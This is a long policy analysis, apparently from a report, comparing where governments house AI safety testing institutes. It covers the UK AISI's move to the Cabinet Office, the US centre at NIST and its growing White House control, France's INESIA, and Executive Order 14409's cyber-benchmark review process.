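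The closest parallel to an AI safety institute is the AEC's panel of outside experts. The panel studied the plans for the Lake Erie reactor but had no power to stop it. The commissioners overruled the panel and tried to keep its report private. In response, Congress established the panel in law in 1957 and required it to publish its reports on licence applications, both over the AEC's opposition. Congress protected the advisers seventeen years before it separated promotion from regulation. This suggests that a duty to publish could remove much of the danger of placing an institute in an industry department, if the institute also keeps control of the wording of its reports.

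These cases may also make dual mandates look worse than they are on average, because investigators study agencies after accidents and scandals, and rarely examine a department that combines the two duties without trouble. The cases show that a dual mandate can corrupt judgement, but not how often it does.

### The case for the industry host

Officials in an industry department hear which models are coming and know who at a developer can answer a technical question. Carrigan recounts that Carolita Kallaur, a senior official at the Minerals Management Service (MMS), made a similar argument in 2001, when she saw "tremendous value" in working with industry and scientists, particularly where conditions were unfamiliar. She was right that regulators could not learn deepwater drilling without the drillers. But MMS had that cooperation and still had no rule on how to conduct the pressure test that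 the Deepwater Horizon crew misread.

The industry minister can also act on what the institute finds. A minister who hands out grants, helps companies find sites for data centres and drafts AI legislation can attach safety conditions to any of them. A separate institute would have to persuade that minister from outside the department. This advantage depends on the minister being willing to make an investor unhappy.

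Finally, a tester that developers trust may get more access, because companies may share an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed, only with people they expect to handle it carefully. Kyle told the UK Parliament that AISI's work depended on such partnerships with developers. But this trust probably depends more on the institute's staff and security than on its host department. Developers might even prefer a host with no stake in their competitors.

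Placing an institute in an industry department therefore makes most sense when the institute is new and needs technical help quickly, and the country has no frontier AI developers. The minister then has fewer domestic companies to protect, though they may still be trying to attract foreign ones. The case for this arrangement is weaker once the department has invested public money in the companies whose models the institute tests.

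### Signs that an outsider can look for

Outsiders rarely see an institute's drafts, but they can compare its publications over time, and delays are the easiest thing to measure. One late report means little, because a developer may need time to fix a weakness before anyone describes it publicly. But if favourable results regularly appear within weeks and unfavourable ones take months, the department should have to explain why.

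Softened summaries are harder to spot, but it helps to compare the summary with the detailed results and with any foreign institute's tests of the same model. It is worth asking why a press release leaves out warnings that appear in the technical section, or includes reassurance that appears nowhere else.

Someone has to keep a copy of the original test plan to detect that the institute has dropped a test. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, so an outsider can check whether a developer met the minister shortly before a test was dropped. The timing would not prove lobbying, since many tests turn out not to work. An institute can answer suspicions of lobbying if it records why it drops each test.

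The older cases suggest other signs. Strauss accepted an invitation to a ground-breaking ceremony before the vote on the permit, and a minister makes a similar commitment by announcing a partnership around a model before testers have finished with it. NISA let the operators write the justification for its own decision, so it matters who drafted a report's explanation of why some risk is acceptable. The AEC moved money out of safety research, and an outsider could look for a similar shift in a department's accounts if testing has its own budget line.

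Slow answers to parliament are a weaker sign, because most of AISI's delay in answering MPs in 2026 came after it moved to the Cabinet Office.

Disclosure of interests can help too, but it usually covers only individuals. The UK government publishes a register of the business interests of Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair. It also describes an agreement with DSIT's permanent secretary, in force from June 2023, that restricted the investments Hogarth could hold. The register does not cover the department's own dealings with AI companies. A public list showing each developer's grants, investment deals and test dates side by side would make those dealings much easier to check.

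## Placing the institute at the centre of government

An institute at the centre of government can warn the prime minister without going through a minister whose main job is to attract AI investment. It is also closer to party politics and, in Britain, shares a department with the officials who want the civil service to use more AI. AISI has belonged to the Cabinet Office only since July 2026, so there is little record to judge. But the taskforce that became AISI also had direct access to a prime minister, so that period offers a comparison.

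### The taskforce of 2023

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. (Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses.) Its first job was to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and spread the use of safe models. Ministers said they had based it on the Vaccines Taskforce, the small unit that bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. In June they appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, but the staff worked in DSIT, an ordinary department, which employed them and paid the taskforce's bills.

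The prime minister's backing brought results quickly. That June, Sunak told London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. The government did not name Hogarth as chair until several days later, so the promise owed more to Sunak's standing with the companies than to the taskforce's work. In September Hogarth reported that DSIT had employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He had since hired several more and recruited an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A new unit in a new department would have struggled to recruit the head of GCHQ to its board in three months without help from No 10.

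The taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, also had a deadline. Sunak had promised a summit on AI safety for the autumn and needed something to show there, which probably hurried officials as much as the reporting line did. He had also taken up AI as a personal cause, and reporting directly to the prime minister helps much less when the prime minister is busy with other issues.

### What moved in July 2026

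Andy Burnham reorganised Whitehall in his first days as prime minister. Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, announced the changes on 21 July (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). The changes split DSIT's work between three departments. Science and innovation joined the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The culture department took the Government Digital Service and online safety, and the Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI.

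Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which brings together No 10, a new unit for regional growth called No 10 North, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and cabinet. The cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, leads it. Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state and minister for the Cabinet Office, is based there too, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’*.

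The new office contains an AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to Prime Minister Burnham, while the taskforce itself reports to Romeo and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gives its remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth, and again names the Vaccines Taskforce as a model. The 2026 taskforce's job is therefore close to the one the 2023 taskforce started with before it turned to safety. The government announced no direct reporting line to the prime minister for AISI, saying only that responsibility for the institute would move.

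The government's stated reason for moving AISI was also about adoption. In *Machinery of Government changes*, it said that the Cabinet Office would lead on AI adoption across the civil service, and that AISI would move there "to deliver this step change". This wording suggests that the move was not intended to make the institute more independent or bring it closer to the intelligence agencies.

The move also fits poorly with the rest of the plan. The government brought a working laboratory into the centre even though it said it wanted to slim the centre down. Under the same plan, it sent the Investment Security Unit, which examines takeovers for security risks, to the business department, and put services such as recruitment and security vetting into an arm's-length agency.

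### Who answers for AISI, and who pays for it

Ministerial responsibility for AISI has moved to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's page *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists the institute in the minister's Cabinet Office portfolio, and the Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair for AISI in September.

The administrative side took longer. Smith had said that the changes would take effect on 21 July "where possible". Two weeks later MPs complained that they still did not know where DSIT's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). In September the government told the Commons science committee that it had still not settled where a few policy areas and corporate functions (work such as payroll, contracts and computer systems) would go, and that it expected to finish by the end of the month,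 according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). When AISI posted its letter to Burnham on 30 November, its website still described it as part of DSIT. The page may simply have been out of date, though one would expect it to have been updated if the transfer was finished.

Narayan answers for AISI in Parliament. He attends cabinet but is not a full member, and Haigh is the department's senior minister. Narayan also holds a post in the business department, where his responsibilities include AI Growth Zones, semiconductors, economy-wide adoption and Sovereign AI, the government's scheme for backing British AI companies. Testing and promotion have belonged to different departments since the break-up of DSIT, but the same minister is still responsible for both. If AISI found a serious fault in a product from a company that Sovereign AI had funded,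 Narayan would hear about it as the institute's minister, but he might want to play it down because he is also responsible for the fund.

The announcements did not say who would hold AISI's budget. When a function moves between British departments, its budget normally moves with it, and Parliament approves the transfer in revised spending plans early in the following year. AISI's budget should therefore pass to the Cabinet Office, whose accounting officer would answer for how the institute spends it, but the plans that would confirm this have not yet been published.

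A change of budget holder could hurt AISI in the long run, because most of the research money that DSIT managed has gone elsewhere. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, and its £9.22 billion budget have moved to the business department, along with responsibility for the AI research resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers. An official who wanted more computing power for AISI used to work for the department that owned the computers and now has to ask another department, although having Narayan in both should help.

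### The case against the break-up, and the case for it

Most critics of the break-up were worried about delay. In the House of Lords, the engineer Lionel Tarassenko said that any such reorganisation would take twelve months. He called that "an eternity in AI", equal to three generations of frontier models, and asked the government to promise that AISI would keep its momentum. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, pointed to Narayan's place in cabinet and confirmed where the institute would go. Her answer made clear who would be in charge, but did not address how the institute would avoid losing a year.

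The technology industry was mostly hostile to closing DSIT. Before the government confirmed its plans, techUK and Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology companies, warned that the closure would, among other things, slow AISI's work. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* reported that Dom Hallas, who runs Startup Coalition, called the abolition "clearly a bad thing" but thought Narayan was the person most likely to make up for it. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Magazine UK that placing AI in the Cabinet Office showed the government saw it as a concern for every department. But responsibility for cyber security went elsewhere, and Carter wondered whether AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would still work closely together.

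University leaders had a different complaint. Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of the University of Birmingham, did not want higher education to become "a small cog" in a large business department, according to Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026). Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, similarly told City AM that science and AI would have to compete there with workers' rights and steel. This is a good argument against putting an institute in the business department, and AISI went to the Cabinet Office instead.

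Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the break-up was a mistake. She argued that DSIT had been able to consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital services, and that Burnham should have given it more backing. She also doubted that the centre would do better at getting the public sector to use AI, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to deliver digital change when it was part of the Cabinet Office.

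Ministers replied that technology was not a separate sector and that giving it its own department risked isolating it. This is a reasonable argument about AI policy in general, since hospitals, schools and armies all use AI. It applies less to AISI, which does one specialised job and has to be housed somewhere. Supporters outside government put more weight on the AI minister's rank. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud company Civo, welcomed the minister's "direct access to cabinet decisions" in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. Bill Mitchell of BCS, the professional body for computing, called a cabinet-level AI minister overdue but warned against disrupting AI governance.

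The Institute for Government favoured both a stronger centre of government and a separate technology department. It had recommended an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in 2024, and its chief executive, Hannah White, called the new office "long overdue". The two positions are compatible, since Burnham could have created the office without closing the department.

Some accounts point to departmental politics instead. City AM's sources said the idea began inside the Cabinet Office, which had lost its digital teams to DSIT in 2024. A columnist in The Spectator Australia blamed bargaining between the culture and business secretaries, who both wanted a share of technology. Neither account would explain why AISI in particular went to the centre, but both suggest that nobody chose its new host based on where a testing body works best.

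### What it costs to move

Creating a new department costs at least £15 million directly and can cost up to £34 million more in lost productivity, according to the Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments*. An earlier study by the same organisation estimated that one large merger cost about £175 million, partly because merged departments have to align their staff's pay.

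These figures are for whole departments, and moving an institute should cost far less. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* gives an estimate that is easier to scale down, in which a fifth of the staff lose roughly 20 per cent of their productivity for ten months or more. For a hundred technical staff, that is equivalent to losing four people over the same period, which AISI could survive.

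Resignations would do more damage. When Britain merged its foreign and development departments, turnover nearly doubled among Grade 6 staff, experienced managers just below the senior civil service. If AISI lost people at that level, it would have to compete with AI companies to replace them. Dunlop lists aligning salaries among the costs of any reorganisation. Specialists on unusually high civil service pay have good reason to worry when a new department reviews their contracts.

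There is no obvious sign yet that AISI has stalled. In October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) said that AISI would publish a first view that afternoon of where technical standards needed to improve, and in November AISI wrote to the prime minister. But published work often begins months earlier, so a slowdown that started in July might not show until 2027.

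### The letter of 29 November

AISI's letter to Burnham is the best evidence so far of what placing an institute at the centre of government offers. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, addressed it to the prime minister, not to Narayan. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026) and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

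The letter is dated a Sunday, and Burnham read from it the next day to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. He said that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. If the institute had been in DSIT, two directors writing directly to the prime minister would have bypassed their secretary of state.

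Burnham also combined the letter's warning with evidence from two other parts of government. He cited figures from the National Cyber Security Centre, which had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. A science minister could have collected the same facts, but would have needed other ministers' agreement before announcing a policy based on them.

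The timing makes the letter weaker evidence of independence. It arrived on a Sunday, the day before the prime minister needed it, and No 10 had almost certainly begun drafting his four principles for the world's governments before then. Burnham told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, that he had talked to the leading AI companies himself, and that the work was part of preparing for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. No 10 published its announcement at 3.14 on the Monday afternoon and the de Zoete and Burnikell letter ten minutes later. It looks as if officials expected the letter, and they may have asked for it. Its contents could still be right, and the directors were careful to say how unsure they were. But the episode does not show what would happen to a letter that came at a bad time.

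Placing an institute at the centre of government also raises the worry that a prime minister who has made AI safety the theme of a G20 presidency might prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. The usual worry is the opposite, that an industry minister might want an institute to play down risks. If AISI's tests in 2027 suggested that some danger had been exaggerated, its directors would have to tell a prime minister who had quoted them internationally.

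### Jade Leung's two jobs

Jade Leung's double role as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser was useful even before the institute moved. The prime minister could ask about a new model and get an answer from someone whose team had tested it, and Leung could tell the testers which decisions were coming up.

The two jobs did not fit together well in other ways either. The Cabinet Office says that as adviser Leung supported work on the public sector, national security and economic growth. An adviser helps to choose a policy and wants it to succeed, but a tester may have to report that it is going badly. If Leung had recommended that the government use a certain company's model, and AISI had then found a fault in it, she would have had a stake in both the recommendation and the finding. There is no evidence that this happened. An institute can reduce the risk by having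 someone else sign off results that bear on the adviser's recommendations.

Leung left both jobs for personal reasons, which showed that the institute's best connection to No 10 had depended on one person. The government said only that it would appoint a new adviser "in due course". Leung became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. These roles are lighter, but they still link AISI to the body meant to spread the use of AI. The taskforce needs a security adviser, and someone who knows AISI's results is a sensible choice, but the institute would be better off if its vice-chair were not also helping to deliver the adoption programme.

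Advisers at the centre also come from a small group of people whom AI companies want to hire. In September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. The committee chair called this a clear conflict of interest. The complaint was about ARIA, not AISI, but AISI tests Anthropic's models. A government that lets one person advise the prime minister and help run the institute should therefore settle in advance what work that person may take on afterwards.

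### France's shared arrangement

France put its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI (INESIA), announced in January 2025, partly at the centre of government. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers it with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

France set up INESIA without making it a separate legal entity. It coordinates four existing public bodies: the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, which does computer science research; the national metrology and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. The researchers stay with their own employers, so France could start without hiring new staff or passing a law, but INESIA's leaders have less control over researchers' daily work than AISI's directors have.

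Britain's AISI shares a department with a taskforce for growth and adoption, while France's INESIA answers to a permanent security secretariat at the centre of government. The secretariat already coordinates ministries and handles secret material, and it stays in place when governments fall. That continuity mattered almost at once, because France changed prime minister in September 2025. The arrangement is likely to make INESIA more secretive, since security officials are used to sharing information only with people who need it, which often excludes the public.

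The economy ministry's role in steering INESIA reintroduces the dual mandate. The ministry's enterprise directorate exists to help French companies, and one of them, Mistral, develops large AI models. The security secretariat can object if the directorate tries to go easy on Mistral. But shared steering makes it harder to know whom to blame. If INESIA failed to test an important model, each of its two supervisors could say that the other should have requested the test.

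### Weighing the centre

The main advantage of placing an institute at the centre of government is that it can influence many departments at once. Different departments deal with different AI risks, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and fraud. A prime minister can tell all of them to act on a finding, and the Cabinet Office exists partly to make them work together. An institute in a science department has to persuade each of them separately.

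Speed is another advantage, but the British record suggests that it comes from the prime minister's interest rather than the institute's place in government. The 2023 taskforce moved fast even though its staff sat in DSIT. The prime minister's authority also doesn't extend to private companies, as AISI found in autumn 2026 when Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute.

The centre of government is exposed to politics, though perhaps no more than DSIT was. AISI has worked under three prime ministers since November 2023, and under three secretaries of state in DSIT. But more can change at once at the centre. When Burnham took over, he replaced all eight Cabinet Office ministers. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* describes this as expected in the department closest to the prime minister. AISI kept the same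 minister only because Narayan moved with it. The American centre is also open to political direction, since the White House can steer it through the commerce secretary.

A prime minister's attention also moves on quickly. AI will matter a great deal to No 10 while Britain holds the G20 presidency. After that, a war or a budget crisis could push it aside, leaving AISI in a department with no large research budget and little experience of running laboratories. In a science department, officials would still know what a laboratory needs even if the minister lost interest.

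Closeness to the adoption drive is the hardest of these problems to judge. The Cabinet Office wants civil servants to use AI, and a damaging test result could delay that. But an organisation that uses AI has to deal with the consequences if a system leaks people's tax records or gives wrong advice about benefits, so the Cabinet Office has a stronger interest in finding faults than a ministry that only wants companies to invest. It could also refuse to buy from a developer that would not let AISI test its models, which is pressure that AISI cannot apply on its own. The danger comes once ministers have announced a purchase or set a target for adoption, because a bad result would then embarrass them and they would have the same reason as an industry minister to want it delayed.

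A government can get much of the benefit without moving the institute. It could give the director a written right to take urgent findings straight to the head of government, as Hogarth could in 2023, and leave staff, computers and budget in a department that can manage them. The right would need to belong to the post so that it did not lapse when an adviser left or a prime minister lost interest. If a government does place the institute at the centre, it should put it under a different minister from the one who runs the adoption programme, something Britain has not done.

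## Placing the institute in a standards agency: the United States

The American centre, CAISI, is further from the head of government than Britain's institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department that writes standards but doesn't enforce them. Being part of NIST gave the centre a scientific reputation and easy relations with AI companies, but little money and no legal power. It also protected the centre from politics less than one might expect of a laboratory. Between April and November 2026, the centre lost two directors, the administration told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models, and its officials began reporting informally to the White House.

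### What NIST offered, and what it lacked

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Placing it in NIST required no new law. NIST's main work is accurate measurement, and in early 2023 it had published a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. Testing a model is a kind of measurement that is poorly understood, so it made sense to give the job to an agency with expertise in measurement.

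It also helped that NIST had no regulatory power, so it could not fine a company that showed it an unreleased model. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. The institute also ran a consortium of more than 280 organisations by the end of 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

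The centre has had trouble getting money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that it started with $10 million and that Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that a loan from a federal fund for modernising technology brought the year's total to about $15 million. But NIST's reputation attracted good people. Transformer described the staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington, and named Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

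Despite that talent, the centre has produced fewer visible results than Britain's AISI. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. The centre may have found some that the companies did not credit to it. AISI also had more than three times as many staff, which probably explains much of the difference.

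### The renaming of 2025

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A month later, reports of layoffs at NIST made the institute's supporters fear for its survival. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive.

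The administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards were voluntary and had never limited anyone.

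By March 2026 the centre had taken on some of the Commerce Department's promotional work, which gave it the kind of dual mandate that usually belongs to the host department. A presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. The first was to support the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy". The others were to encourage the use of American AI abroad, track competition with China, support secure deployment and protect American AI from adversaries.

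The centre kept testing models after it was renamed. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated its deals with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's directions and the president's AI plan. The centre now had access to more companies than before the administration dropped "safety" from its name. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

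### Two directors and a decision made elsewhere

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became the centre's director. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall.

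Burns's removal shows how little protection a scientific host agency can offer. The White House bypassed both the commerce secretary and the director of NIST to remove a person it disliked. The centre's longer reporting line also gave it little say in important decisions.

The clearest example came when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to suspend access to them. The Commerce Department, which hosts the centre, formally made the decision, but Transformer reported that it came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials briefed Fall on what it could do, but neither the test nor the briefing appears to have affected the outcome much.

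Companies had noticed which officials had influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about safety at Anthropic to Bessent, who had no direct responsibility for testing AI. Any government can ignore a good laboratory, but it is easier to ignore one that sits several layers below the people who make the decision.

### The halt to public reports

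In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

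The pause was only partial. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI came out in July, and the centre's web page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Both models are Chinese, so the pause may have applied mainly to American ones, although the administration has not said so.

Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 required the centre to study whether these models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions and, where appropriate, to publish the results. Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing this part of its findings, and asked Lutnick to justify the decision by 1 September. This omission is harder to defend than silence about a model's cyber abilities, because results about propaganda seem unlikely to help hackers.

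The centre also continued to publish advice on methods. NIST has announced its guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. The draft is open for comment until February 2027. This is the ordinary work of a standards agency and is useful to other testers. But it does not tell the public whether a particular model is dangerous, and doing so was the more valuable part of the centre's work.

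### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order behind the pause was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 sets up a way for the government to examine powerful models before release and gives most of that work to security agencies.

The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to design the system. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three departments must consult several others, including the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, but the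 order does not mention CAISI.

The departments must first build a classified benchmark that measures a model's advanced cyber abilities. They must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the director of the NSA makes this determination and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other officials from the Department of War. NIST can comment on the design of the tests, but the NSA does not have to consult it on the score.

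The departments must then design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The general public may have to wait longer for the model.

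The last part of section 3 says that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find some risks. The order also provided no new money.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. CAISI can still work on some of these risks. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical threats. A centre that leads only the unclassified tests will usually be an adviser on the most sensitive ones. CAISI's role may be larger in practice than the order suggests, since Transformer had heard that it would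 be "crucial" to the voluntary standards.

### Should the NSA set the test and also mark it?

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. If the threshold were too high, a dangerous model would escape review, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

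There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A published benchmark would show foreign governments which kinds of attack the NSA worries about and which ones it has missed. Developers could also train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make their scores unreliable.

But none of this requires the same official to write the standard and apply it. The Federation suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards, while the security agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. The Federation concedes that this would add time and expense. The centres it names also already work for the Department of Defense, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.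 Still, a second group of experts could catch an error without anyone having to publish the test questions.

The NSA may also have its own interest in these models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a separate memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, much as an industry department does. There is no evidence that this has affected a designation, but the process is classified, so any evidence would probably be secret.

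The government does not appear to have published the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details of its contents. Companies were due to discuss it at the White House the next day. Two months later, the Federation was still working from the text of the order and wrote that there were no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It wanted NIST to write and publish them, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This would suit a standards agency, because it could publish the qualifications without making the tests public.

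### A new name and a White House reporting line

In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name came from Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the campaign as an effort to change the public story about the technology. Other departments had to adopt the term too. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts how the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who said "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights. The new name reveals little about the centre's work, but it is awkward for a standards agency, whose job includes defining terms, to take its vocabulary from a branding campaign.

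A change in who directs the centre's staff matters more. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

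A senior Commerce official quoted in the same story said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly. That would have been around April, when the White House removed Burns. If the official was right, the White House had been partly managing the centre for months while NIST was still its formal host.

The Associated Press gave a fuller account on 8 November. Its story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes the White House arrangement as informal and recent. It cites two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff from reprisals. They said officials at the centre had been asked to report to "an office of the White House", which the story does not name. It is unclear whether this is the arrangement The Information described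 or a looser version of it.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on matters from cyber security to biological weapons, or that the centre might change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre's tests counted for little in the decision on Mythos and Fable, which gives their view some support.

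The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI". It neither confirmed nor denied the reporting arrangement, and it did not explain how the force would relate to the centre. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and is responsible for coordinating the government's work on AI, so he may become another senior official who makes requests of the centre.

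An informal reporting line is worse for accountability than an open transfer. Kratsios and Cairncross both hold Senate-confirmed posts, and Congress can ask them to testify. But if their authority over the centre isn't written down, each can refer questions to Lutnick, and Lutnick can say that the White House made the decision. Staff are also in a difficult position when a White House request conflicts with a NIST instruction.

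The Commerce Department has removed its ban on political interference in science. Such a ban gives scientists a rule to cite when a superior asks for a different result, though it cannot stop a determined president. A standards agency has more to lose than most parts of the department because it depends on people believing its measurements.

### Bills to put the centre in law

The centre has no statute of its own, and several members of Congress want to give it one. The bill that has made the most progress is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The bill would keep the centre in NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

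The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), drafted shortly before the bill's introduction, addresses the centre's lack of influence. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The centre could run both classified and unclassified tests. These provisions would have given Fall a legal right to take part in the discussions about Mythos, although nobody would have had to follow Fall's advice.

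The draft does less for independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so a White House that disliked a future director could treat them as it did Collin Burns. The director "may" publish the centre's evaluations but would not have to, and a superior could press the director not to. The centre could not publish a developer's information without its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer. These protections would encourage companies to share their models but would keep some findings from the public.

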